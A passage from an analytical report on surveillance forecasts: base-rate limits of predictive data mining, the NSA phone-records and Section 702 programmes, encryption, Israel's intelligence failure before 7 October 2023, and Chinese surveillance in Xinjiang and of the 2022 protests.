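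In other ways the example is too pessimistic, because investigators can combine several kinds of evidence. Suppose a person becomes a suspect only after failing three tests, each of which wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people. If the tests make unrelated mistakes, only about 300 innocent people fail all three, along with about 2,910 plotters, and precision rises to 91 percent. But the mistakes are often related. A man with family in Yemen is likely to fly, phone and send money there, so tests based on travel, calls and payments may all flag him for the same innocent reason. The decoys of the Gulf War fooled several sensors at once in a similar way.

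Starting with a smaller group also helps. Suppose agents examine 10,000 people who have been in contact with known terrorists, and 100 of them are plotters. A test with the 1 percent error rate now flags 99 plotters and 99 innocent people, so half of its alarms are correct. But this method cannot find a plotter who has no known contact with terrorists.

Kim Taipale, a researcher on technology and security policy, made a similar defence of prediction in his Senate testimony. He argued that critics had imagined a single test applied to unconnected individuals, while a real system would work in stages and use the links between people (Taipale 2007). He was right that the base-rate calculation does not prove such a search impossible. It shows how low the error rate must be, and more capable AI that reads messages as well as transaction records might make far fewer errors. His defence still depends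 on finding evidence that distinguishes plotters from everyone else, and in 2007 nobody had shown that transaction records contained it.

### Why fraud is easier to find

Banks already used software to find thieves among millions of customers, which made TIA seem plausible. Jeff Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute explained in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) why the comparison with banks was misleading. They defined data mining as searching data for previously unknown patterns and using them to make predictions.

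A card company sees many thousands of frauds and soon learns from its customers which alarms were right. Thieves change their methods, but the company keeps getting new examples. Major terrorist attacks were rare, and each differed from the last in its planning and execution, so software had no reliable pattern to learn. Invented attacks, such as those DARPA planned to use, could not replace real examples, because nobody knew whether real terrorists would behave the same way. The shortage of examples also meant nobody could check a claim that a system caught 99 percent of plotters.

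Mistakes also do much less harm in fraud detection. Schneier noted that a false alarm may mean only a phone call from the card company, whereas suspected terrorists may face surveillance, questioning or a ban on flying. Harper (2007) told the Senate that predictive data mining would expose Americans to investigation for lawful behaviour.

Jonas and Harper thought that ordinary detective work would have done more to prevent the attacks of 2001. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the future hijackers, had an American visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. The two men had lived together in San Diego, and the hijackers shared post office boxes, frequent-flyer numbers and credit card numbers, according to a passage from the paper quoted by the Technology Liberation Front (2006). Investigators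 might have found other hijackers by following these links from the two men. The opportunity is easier to see in hindsight, but taking it would have required a search for two named people rather than for a pattern in everybody's records.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar conclusion. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Charles Vest, a former president of MIT, led the study committee. The committee found data mining useful against consumer fraud but less useful against terrorism, because so little was known about which patterns indicate an attack. It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor a desirable aim for research. Better methods and data than those of 2008 could overturn its judgement about feasibility, but its objection to the aim does not depend on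 how well the technology works.

### What the phone records produced

From October 2001, the NSA collected the records of most telephone calls in the United States, first on President Bush's orders and from 2006 under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Each record listed the two phone numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not what anyone said. The agency kept the records for five years.

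Unlike TIA, the phone-records programme started with a "seed", a number that analysts already had reason to link to terrorism. They looked up every number the seed had been in contact with, then those numbers' contacts, and, until 2014, the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 75 new contacts, one seed would lead to 5,625 numbers after two steps and about 420,000 after three. Analysts used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. The base-rate calculation is less damaging to this programme than to TIA because each search began with a suspect.

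The early leads were still mostly useless. The FBI reviewed a sample of the leads it received between 2001 and 2004 from the president's surveillance programme, which also included wiretaps. It judged that 1.2 percent had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist or recruiting an informant. That rate could be worthwhile if leads were quick to check, but agents complained that they took time away from more promising work.

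After Snowden revealed the phone-records programme in June 2013, Alexander said the NSA's surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities around the world. That figure covered both the phone-records programme and targeted surveillance of foreigners. In October he conceded to a Senate committee that the phone records had been decisive in perhaps one or two cases.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, investigated the programme. Its chairman described the Board's January 2014 report to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The Board found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the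 Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Ordinary court orders for a suspect's phone records could have supplied much of the same information.

Three of the Board's five members wanted to end the programme. The two dissenters replied that it also helped analysts set priorities and rule out suspected links to people in the United States. A count of foiled plots leaves out this benefit, but the majority considered it too small to justify keeping records of nearly everyone's calls.

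In 2015 Congress ended the bulk programme and left the records with the phone companies. With court approval, the NSA could still get records up to two steps from a suspect's number. In 2018, with only 11 targets, it received more than 430 million records. That year it deleted everything it had collected under the new law because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the replacement programme in early 2019.

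The Board (PCLOB) reviewed this second version in 2020 and found that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into a person named in one and took no further action, while the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation. Board members attributed some of the low yield to changes in technology since the programme began. By then, many people were talking through internet apps, which do not create phone-company call records.

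### Targeted collection under Section 702

The Board was much more favourable about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. This law lets the NSA target foreigners abroad and require American internet and phone companies to hand over the targets' communications, including the content. A court approves the general procedures once a year but does not approve each target. In July 2014 the Board found that the programme had been valuable and effective. In about 30 of the cases it examined, information from Section 702 had alerted the government to a terrorist or plot it had not known about.

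In the best-known case, the NSA was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when a man in the United States wrote to it in September 2009, asking for advice on making explosives. The NSA told the FBI, which identified him as Najibullah Zazi and arrested him before he could bomb the New York subway. The case supports a forecast that surveillance will reveal intent, but the discovery depended on the NSA already monitoring the courier and being able to read what Zazi wrote.

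Michigan Public (2026) reported that the government now defends Section 702 mainly by saying that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from it. This shows that officials use the programme heavily, but not how much they would have learned without it, which was the test that the phone-records programme failed. The Board's 30 cases are better evidence, though agencies selected many of them and outsiders cannot check most of the files.

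The Section 702 programme has also become very large. The government had about 89,000 targets in 2013, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports 349,823 in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the NSA collects the American's messages too, and FBI agents can search for them without a warrant. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. In 2023 a majority of the Board still considered the whole programme highly valuable but found little value in many of the FBI's searches for Americans. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics still disagree about what the numbers show, even after Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024.

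### Encryption and "going dark"

While the NSA was trying to collect everything, the FBI was forecasting that investigators would soon see much less. In 2011 its general counsel, Valerie Caproni, warned Congress that the bureau was "going dark", meaning it was increasingly unable to get communications even with a court order. FBI director James Comey repeated the warning in 2014, after Apple had begun encrypting iPhones in a way that even Apple could not undo.

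Snowden's disclosures sped up the adoption of encryption. Google encrypted the links between its data centres after learning that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping them. WhatsApp, which had a billion users, finished introducing end-to-end encryption in April 2016, so that only the sender and the recipient could read a message. Firefox users loaded about 40 percent of web pages over encrypted connections at the end of 2015 and about 80 percent by 2020. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in 2016 that the leaks had brought commercial encryption forward by about seven years.

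Some terrorists had adapted long before then. Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, and his courier drove far from it before switching on a mobile phone. The CIA found the house in 2010 by following the courier, whose identity it had learned partly from prisoners.

The FBI's forecast was right about the content of messages. A company cannot hand over messages it cannot decrypt, even under Section 702. But investigators lost less than "going dark" suggested, because companies still hold account details, connection records, location data and many unencrypted backups. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had greatly exaggerated when it said there were almost 7,800 phones it could not open. The *Washington Post* reported an internal estimate of about 1,200.

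Investigators also adapted. From 2018 the FBI secretly helped run ANOM, an encrypted phone service for criminals that sent the FBI a copy of every message. Because the FBI controlled the phones, it did not have to break the encryption. It collected about 27 million messages, and police in many countries had arrested more than 800 people by the time the operation became public in 2021. In late 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, federal officials advised Americans to use encrypted apps.

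### American surveillance law in 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on its renewal. The law lets existing court approvals run until they expire, and the surveillance court had reportedly issued a one-year approval in March. Supporters of renewal had warned that collection would "go dark" on 12 June, which the Brennan Center for Justice's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) correctly called a myth.

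Once that approval expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target it wants to monitor this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). It will have to show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one, which would be impractical for hundreds of thousands of people.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January. He predicted that a renewal early next year would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Some supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November Congress had not decided whether to include it. Senator Ron Wyden, who led the fight against TIA in 2003, opposes renewal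 without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to achieving them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

The reformers mainly want to require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications. They also want to stop agencies from buying personal data that would otherwise require a court order, as Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) explains. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged that it buys some records of Americans' internet use. Companies now sell many of the kinds of commercial records that Poindexter wanted to search, including records of people's movements and purchases. A warrant rule for Section 702 would restrict searches of messages the government already holds, but it would not limit how many foreigners the NSA can target or what agencies can buy.

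## Israel's surveillance of Gaza and the attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 the Islamist group Hamas led thousands of attackers from Gaza into Israel, where they killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The attack surprised Israel, although Gaza should have been one of the easiest places to prevent surprise through total surveillance. Israel's task there looked much easier than that of the American agencies, which had to look for a few plotters among hundreds of millions of people. Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, roughly 1/375 of the box in Martin Libicki's 1995 forecast. Its borders were closed, and Israel had studied Hamas, its main enemy there, for decades.

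### The barrier and what it was for

In December 2021 Israel finished a 65-kilometre barrier around Gaza at a cost of about $1.1 billion. A steel fence six metres high stood above a buried concrete wall with sensors that could detect digging. Radars and hundreds of cameras covered the ground in front of it, and soldiers in distant control rooms could fire machine guns mounted on towers. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, intercepted calls and messages inside Gaza, and software combined the data to suggest targets. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had published a book in 2021 on how people and AI working together would transform fields such as intelligence.

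When the barrier opened, the defence minister, Benny Gantz, said it took away one of the capabilities Hamas had tried to develop, meaning tunnels into Israel. According to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, the army came to rely on a much broader forecast, that it could contain any attack at the fence, and reduced the number of troops there.

### What Israel knew before the attack

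In 2018 Israeli intelligence obtained an outline of Hamas's invasion plan, which the army called "Jericho Wall", and in May 2022 it obtained a detailed version, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*. The later document ran to about 40 pages. Bergman and Goldman's *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago* reported that it called for a rocket barrage, drones to destroy the cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas did all of this on 7 October. The plan gave no date, and Israeli experts thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities.

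In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's operations division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but Zitun reports that nobody acted on the order. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of Jericho Wall about two weeks after the attack.

Several junior soldiers saw the danger. The conscripts who watched the border cameras, most of them young women, reported Hamas fighters openly training to destroy border posts and attack mock-up tanks. One of them, Noa Melman, wrote three reports, according to *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025). Senior officers thought the training was to maintain the fighters' skills and morale. In July 2023 a Unit 8200 analyst warned that a day-long Hamas exercise had closely followed the Jericho Wall plan. According to The Jerusalem Post, a colonel called the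 scenario "totally imaginative" and recommended patience. A few weeks or days before the attack, a sergeant in the unit, whom the inquiries call V, wrote in an email that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" (quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute).

The signs of the last night began with SIM cards. Hamas fighters were activating Israeli cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. The Jerusalem Post compiled a timeline of what followed:

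| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 p.m., 6 October | Finkelman, by now head of Southern Command, learns of the SIM cards from the Shin Bet, the internal security service. |
| Midnight | He and his intelligence chief consider a drill, a minor attack or a raid by at most dozens of fighters. They plan a full review for 10 a.m. |
| 3 a.m. | Finkelman holds the review early. Nobody on the call sees an immediate threat. |
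| 3:30 a.m. | The Shin Bet warns that Hamas might attempt a small raid. |
| 4 a.m. | Halevi discusses the signs with other commanders. He orders more drone surveillance, which does not take place, and has an aircraft moved south. |
| 6:29 a.m. | Hamas fires its rockets and invades. |
| About 8 a.m. | Officers act on the order to move the aircraft. |

### How Hamas hid its preparations

Hamas let Israel see things that had an innocent explanation. Its exercises were public and frequent, so another one caused little alarm. Protests along the fence in the summer of 2023 gave its men cover to place explosives there. Hamas stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, which suggested it wanted calm. Jones and Pinfold think Hamas members probably also said what Israel expected to hear, knowing it was listening.

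Hamas kept the date of the attack to a small circle, much as Ukraine did before it entered Kursk. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that ordinary fighters kept to their usual routine and got their orders only at around 4 a.m. The Israeli army later concluded that Hamas had briefed dozens of people on the afternoon before the attack and hundreds by that evening. On either account, the people most likely to reveal the date knew it for less than a day.

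### Whether Israel lacked data

There are three main explanations for the failure, and the evidence for all of them comes largely from the army's investigations of itself. A panel under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed 25 of these investigations and judged only 10 to be sound, according to The JC. The first inquiries had not covered the handling of Jericho Wall, so the army appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has opposed an independent state inquiry. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that parliament approved a bill for one by 65 votes to 50 on 25 November 2026, but that the bill must pass three more votes.

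One explanation is that Israel had stopped collecting the data it needed. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes an army finding that Unit 8200 tracked Hamas's senior leaders but had a policy of not monitoring lower-ranking commanders and fighters. *The New York Times* had reported in 2023 that the unit stopped listening to Hamas's hand-held radios about a year before the attack because it thought this was a waste of effort. Hamas began to brief its men on the Friday afternoon before the attack, and one captured fighter said he had time to phone his family and say goodbye. Investigators wrote that the army was "deaf and blind" even that afternoon.

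Israel may also have had too few informants. Recruiting them reportedly became harder after it withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005, but Jones and Pinfold note that the number of agents it had in 2023 is unknown. Numa criticised the army for using technology in place of experts. He said he was shocked that some officers thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and Arab culture (Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026)). AI can now do much more than transcribe, and could cheaply follow the calls of thousands of minor fighters, but it could not have interpreted calls that nobody intercepted.

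The Turgeman panel rejected lack of information as the cause. According to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the panel's summary stated that the available intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". This is compatible with the army's finding about the fighters' phones, because Israel had excellent data on what Hamas could do and how it would do it, but very little on when. The lack of data on timing helps to explain why no alarm sounded on Friday evening, but not why the army had spent more than a year without preparing for a plan it possessed.

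### Whether Israel misread the data

The second explanation is that officers misread the data because they were sure Hamas feared Israel's response too much to start a war. Israel had allowed Qatari money into Gaza and given thousands of Gazans permits to work in Israel, partly to give Hamas something to lose. An army summary quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) describes a decades-long misunderstanding of Hamas.

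The best evidence for this explanation is that V and a few others read much the same material correctly. In September 2023 the army also asked "red teams", groups whose job is to question accepted views, to re-examine the belief that Hamas was deterred, and they largely agreed with it. At least one agency, Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had apparently judged that Hamas was not deterred, according to an October 2026 report by Ronen Bergman and Yuval Rubovitch (*The document Netanyahu published is full of lies and distortions*).

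In defence of the officers on duty, most of the signs had appeared before without an attack. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Hamas activated 45 SIM cards in the days before the attack, and that agents discounted them because a similar number had come on a year earlier. This was a reasonable use of past false alarms. How much weight such signs deserve depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose that each of three signs appears on 90 percent of nights before an attack and on 5 percent of ordinary nights, and that the signs are otherwise unrelated. All three appear together:

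- If an attack comes on one night in 1,000, the chance of an attack is now about 85 percent.
- If an attack comes on one night in a million, the chance is about 0.6 percent.

An officer who was sure that Hamas was deterred could therefore see every sign and still go back to bed. But the first figure is too high for the real case, because the signs were related. A drill, or fear of an Israeli strike, could have led Hamas to switch on phones, move rocket crews and send commanders underground all at once. Finkelman had warned in 2022 that Hamas could achieve surprise if Israel mistook its preparations for a drill or for fear of an Israeli attack, but according to Zitun, he made both mistakes himself on the night before the attack.

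Even a 5 percent chance of an invasion would have justified waking the troops, since they would have lost little more than a night's sleep to a false alarm. But commanders also feared revealing their sources. If soldiers along the fence suddenly took up positions, Hamas might realise that Israel had detected the SIM cards. The army's inquiry concluded that commanders could have raised readiness without exposing the sources.

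### Whether the response failed

The third explanation is that the defence failed once Hamas had destroyed the sensors. Drones dropped explosives on cameras, communications towers and remote-controlled guns, and the attackers broke through the fence in at least 60 places. They overran bases where the camera observers worked and killed many of the observers. The headquarters of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, lost control within hours, and senior commanders were slow to realise it.

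Hamas blinded the cameras only when the attack began, so their loss cannot explain the surprise. It does partly explain why help took so long to arrive and why so many people died. The army had read in Jericho Wall, Hamas's attack plan, exactly how Hamas meant to destroy the cameras. Even with working cameras, the division would have had too few soldiers. Southern Command's worst case had been about 70 attackers, but about 5,000 came. The division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, of whom 157 died that day. The army had relied on information in place of troops, as the US Army had planned to rely on it in place of armour in Future Combat Systems.

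The false belief about Hamas probably did the most damage, since it also contributed to the other two failures. Officers who expected no war saw little point in listening to minor fighters or keeping more companies at the fence. But the missing data also mattered, because even a commander who thought Hamas was deterred would have found it hard to dismiss hundreds of fighters discussing an invasion that night.

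### The surprise of 1973

Fifty years and a day earlier, on 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria had surprised Israel with a joint attack. A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed what Israelis still call "the concept", a belief that Egypt was years away from being able to fight. Then, too, a junior intelligence officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, had warned that Egypt's exercises were a cover for an attack, and his superiors had ignored him.

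Israel had more warning before the 1973 war than before the 2023 attack. The night before the war, a highly placed Egyptian source told the Mossad it was coming, and the army began calling up reserves the next morning. In 2023 nobody discussed calling them up. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) quotes Uri Bar-Joseph, a leading historian of the 1973 failure, who says many intelligence officers saw the danger in 1973, whereas most of the directorate was wrong in 2023. Fifty years of improvements in sensors had therefore not given Israel an earlier warning. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because two armies massing tanks are easier to see than militiamen who live at home.

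The American political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Signs of an attack are usually ambiguous, so analysts interpret them through their existing beliefs, which are usually sound. An agency can raise the alarm on weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms, and commanders will learn to ignore its warnings. It can appoint official dissenters, but their dissent becomes routine. The red teams of September 2023 fit this argument rather well. The Turgeman panel's view that the attack was foreseeable doesn't refute Betts, who argued that some failures will happen over many cases, not that any particular one is unavoidable.

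Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, treats success in warning as a matter of degree, and separates judging a threat from communicating it and from getting leaders to act. V judged the threat correctly, but the organisation communicated it very badly. Shlomi Binder, who headed the operations division in October 2023, had never been briefed on Jericho Wall, and he heard about the warning signs on the night before the attack five hours after they began (Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*). Intelligence organisations can more realistically improve how they communicate warnings than eliminate surprise.

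### How the forecasts for Gaza scored

Gantz's forecast about tunnels came true. The attackers crossed above ground, partly because the barrier had made tunnelling so difficult. Israel could see well where it chose to look, and its cameras recorded the rehearsals in detail. A few analysts judged Hamas's intent correctly, but the institutions above them did not, so Israel collected the evidence without knowing what Hamas wanted. The forecast that the army could contain an attack at the fence was completely wrong.

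One case cannot show how often surveillance prevents surprise attacks, and most of the attacks that Israel stopped early are secret. The same intelligence services did very well against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. In September 2024, after years of secretly penetrating the organisation, Israel blew up thousands of pagers carried by its members and then killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Gaza was also not a test of total surveillance, because Unit 8200 had decided not to monitor the phones and radios most likely to reveal the date of the attack.

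## Forecasts of a fully watched population, and the case of China

Israel had to watch Gaza from outside, but a government that watches its own population can also issue identity cards, license the phone companies and send officials into people's homes. In the 1990s some forecasters expected cameras and databases to expose everyone, while others expected the internet to make government control impossible. China is the largest test of both forecasts.

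### Brin's two cities

David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* (1998) opens with two cities full of cameras. Brin expected cameras to spread whatever the law said. He thought a ban would only lead the rich and powerful to use smaller, better-hidden cameras, while ordinary people wrongly believed they had privacy. He wanted citizens to demand access to the cameras instead.

He was right that the cameras would spread. He put the number in Britain at more than 300,000 in 1998, and Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) gives a market researcher's estimate of 176 million for China in 2016. Some laws, such as San Francisco's 2019 ban on police use of facial recognition, have limited what police may do with cameras but have rarely removed them.

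Brin's forecast that street crime would nearly vanish was much less accurate. He relied on early reports from British towns, including a claim that crime in the watched parts of King's Lynn had fallen to one seventieth of its former level. In 2019 Eric Piza and three other criminologists reviewed 40 years of research that compared places with and without cameras. They found that cameras reduced crime by about 13 percent on average, mostly in car parks, and had no clear effect on violence.

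Schneier (2008) objected to Brin's remedy in *Privacy and Power* because equal access to information does not make people equal. If a police officer and a citizen see each other's identity papers, the officer gains more, because only the officer can make an arrest. Watching the police can still work where other institutions act on what people record. In May 2020 a teenager's phone video of George Floyd's death contradicted the Minneapolis police department's first account and helped to convict an officer of murder. In China, censors can delete such a video and police can detain whoever posted it.

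### The forecast that the internet would free societies

In June 1989 Ronald Reagan, who had just left the White House, predicted that "the David of the microchip" would bring down the Goliath of totalitarianism. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, told governments that they had no means of enforcement that internet users need fear. President Clinton said in March 2000 that controlling the internet in China would be "like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall".

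China then had around 10 million internet users and now has more than 1.1 billion, but the Communist Party remains in control. The government blocks many foreign websites at the points where data cables enter the country. It also holds Chinese companies responsible for what their users post and requires people to register phone numbers and accounts under their real names. Software can get around the blocks, as Barlow's generation expected, but most people mainly use a few Chinese apps whose owners need the government's permission to operate.

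In a 2013 study, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left up much harsh criticism of officials but removed posts that might bring crowds together. The optimists were partly right about visibility, because the internet gave Chinese people more information and more ways to complain. But the outcome they predicted did not happen in China, and they had overlooked how much a phone could reveal about its owner.

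### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Surveillance went furthest in Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to most of China's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. Riots in its capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013. In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it would build a program to collect data on citizens' everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. The resulting system is called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

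Human Rights Watch obtained the platform's phone app in 2018 and hired a German security company to reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the central computers, so they could see what the app prompted officials to collect and investigate, but not everything the central system did with the data.

The platform draws on facial-recognition cameras, checkpoints, records of package deliveries, and devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones. Officials also visit homes and enter details, down to a resident's height in centimetres. The platform links this information to each person's national identity number and flags anything it treats as abnormal, such as using a lot of electricity, leaving one's registered area without permission, or using any of 51 network tools, among them WhatsApp. Many of the rules seem simple. For example, if the driver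 of a car is not its registered owner, the app prompts an officer to investigate the driver. Officials then decide, without a court, whether to detain the person.

The platform flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" after she received just four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. The caller was her sister, who lived abroad. Police questioned the woman about her sister, and officials sent the woman to a camp.

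The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) obtained secret bulletins showing that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, formally arrested 706, and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. The rest included people police could not find and dead people whose identity cards others were using.

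Two thirds of that week's alarms therefore led to detention, but officials had instructions to detain anyone they could not clear of suspicion, so this figure does not show how many alarms were correct. A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, analysed in Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), is a better guide. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 percent of these detentions, and they did not accuse even those people of committing, supporting or plotting violence. About four in five of those people were on the list because of a relative. People suspected of attacks would probably have gone to prison rather than a camp, so the list cannot show whether the platform ever found any.

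The government's own figures also suggest very low precision. In 2019 it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Even if all of them were among the million people the camps may have held, they would have made up about 1.3 percent of the detainees, and Chinese law defines terrorism very broadly.

The platform also gave officials more work than they could do carefully. One of them told Human Rights Watch that quotas led his colleagues to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people they thought lazy. Later, when the platform lost track of a villager, officials would ask whether he had been working in his fields and record a yes without checking, so the central system stored false reports from its own staff. The platform also depended on the 200,000 officials Xinjiang's government had sent out to visit and watch households.

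China's government says its measures ended terrorist attacks in Xinjiang. Outsiders cannot properly check this claim, because the government tightly controls news of violence there. If the claim is true, it supports the forecast that surveillance would bring control, but not CETC's forecast that data would predict terrorism. Detaining up to a million people and putting police on every street might prevent attacks even if nobody could tell who was planning one.

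A system meant to deter a population does not need to identify dangerous people accurately, and the platform's broad rules may even have made it more frightening. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), told ICIJ that people's fear came partly from not knowing "when you're not OK".

### The social credit system

Many people abroad paid more attention to a different Chinese programme, social credit. In October 2018 the American vice-president, Mike Pence, said that by 2020 China's rulers aimed to have an "Orwellian system" that would control nearly every part of life through a "social credit score". Other accounts described an algorithm that would watch all citizens and give each a single score.

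No such score exists. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, describes the real system as fragmented, not very digital and concerned mainly with businesses. Regulators planned to grade companies from A to D and to inspect the riskier ones more closely. The system also includes blacklists. The best known is the courts' list of people who have not obeyed judgments, such as orders to repay a debt. People on it are not allowed to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. This penalty follows from a court case rather than a score, and by mid-2019 the authorities had blocked nearly 27 million attempts to buy plane tickets.

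The stories about scores had some basis in local experiments. The city of Rongcheng planned to deduct points for littering and jaywalking, and Suining reportedly did so for petitioning the government. Official media criticised several of these schemes, and in 2019 the central government said cities could not use scores to punish people. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and limited it to rewards. Brussee compares the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes and notes that few people use them. In The Wire China's *The Grand Experiment* (2023), Adam Knight, a researcher at Leiden University, spoke of a "post-social credit era".

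Pence was describing an aim, and some Chinese officials had wanted personal scores. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2016 that it would explore them. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* therefore qualified its denial with "at least not yet". But the forecast was wrong about the date and the method. Brussee argues that the government had little use for a score covering everyone because it already had better ways to suppress the few people it considered dangerous. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* found that security platforms had advanced quickly and faced far fewer limits than social credit. Foreign critics were right to worry about surveillance in China, but they often focused on social credit rather than these platforms.

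### Facial recognition and local unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best estimate of whether surveillance technology reduces unrest in China. The paper matches 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition software in each prefecture, the level of government below a province. When unrest rose in a prefecture, its police bought more of the software in the next three months.

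This makes the effect of the software hard to measure. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might suggest that facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which neither police nor protesters can choose. They used 18 weather measures, and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have. They then tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places where police already had more facial recognition.

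The figures here are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. Where police had an average amount of facial recognition software, weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more of the software, the increase was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together reduced the weather's effect by more than half, while cameras without the software did not reduce it. Software bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect, so the result probably does not just reflect less unrest in modern, well-run cities.

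The evidence is good but not conclusive. The main result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, although some versions of the calculation meet it. Police did not buy the software at random, so another difference between prefectures could explain part of the effect. Nearly half of the events were threats, such as threats of a boycott, rather than protests, though the results were similar for each type. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

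The results cannot show how the software reduced protests. Police may have caught organisers before they could act again, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them. Neither explanation requires the police to know in advance who is planning a protest.

### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed at least ten people. Many Chinese people believed that barriers put up to enforce Covid lockdowns had trapped the victims. The next night crowds marched in Urumqi, which is in the most heavily watched region of the country. By the end of the weekend people were protesting in Shanghai, Beijing and more than a dozen other cities. Many held blank sheets of paper to mock the censors, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping, China's leader, to resign.

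The police had not prevented the protests, but they traced many participants within days. *The New York Times* described a man in Beijing who had covered his face with a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket to lose the plainclothes officers following him. The police called him the next day and said his phone had been near the protest. Twenty minutes later, three officers were at his door, although he had not told them where he lived. In Shanghai, officers stopped people in the street and searched their phones for foreign apps.

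Tracing protesters afterwards is much easier than identifying them beforehand. If phone records show 2,000 phones near a protest and 1,000 of their owners took part, police who question all 2,000 will be right half the time. The day before, police would have had to find the same 1,000 people among Beijing's 22 million residents. A test that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand other residents would have produced about 22,000 false alarms, so only about 4 percent of the people it flagged would have been protesters. This calculation also assumes that the protesters had already decided to go, and many had not.

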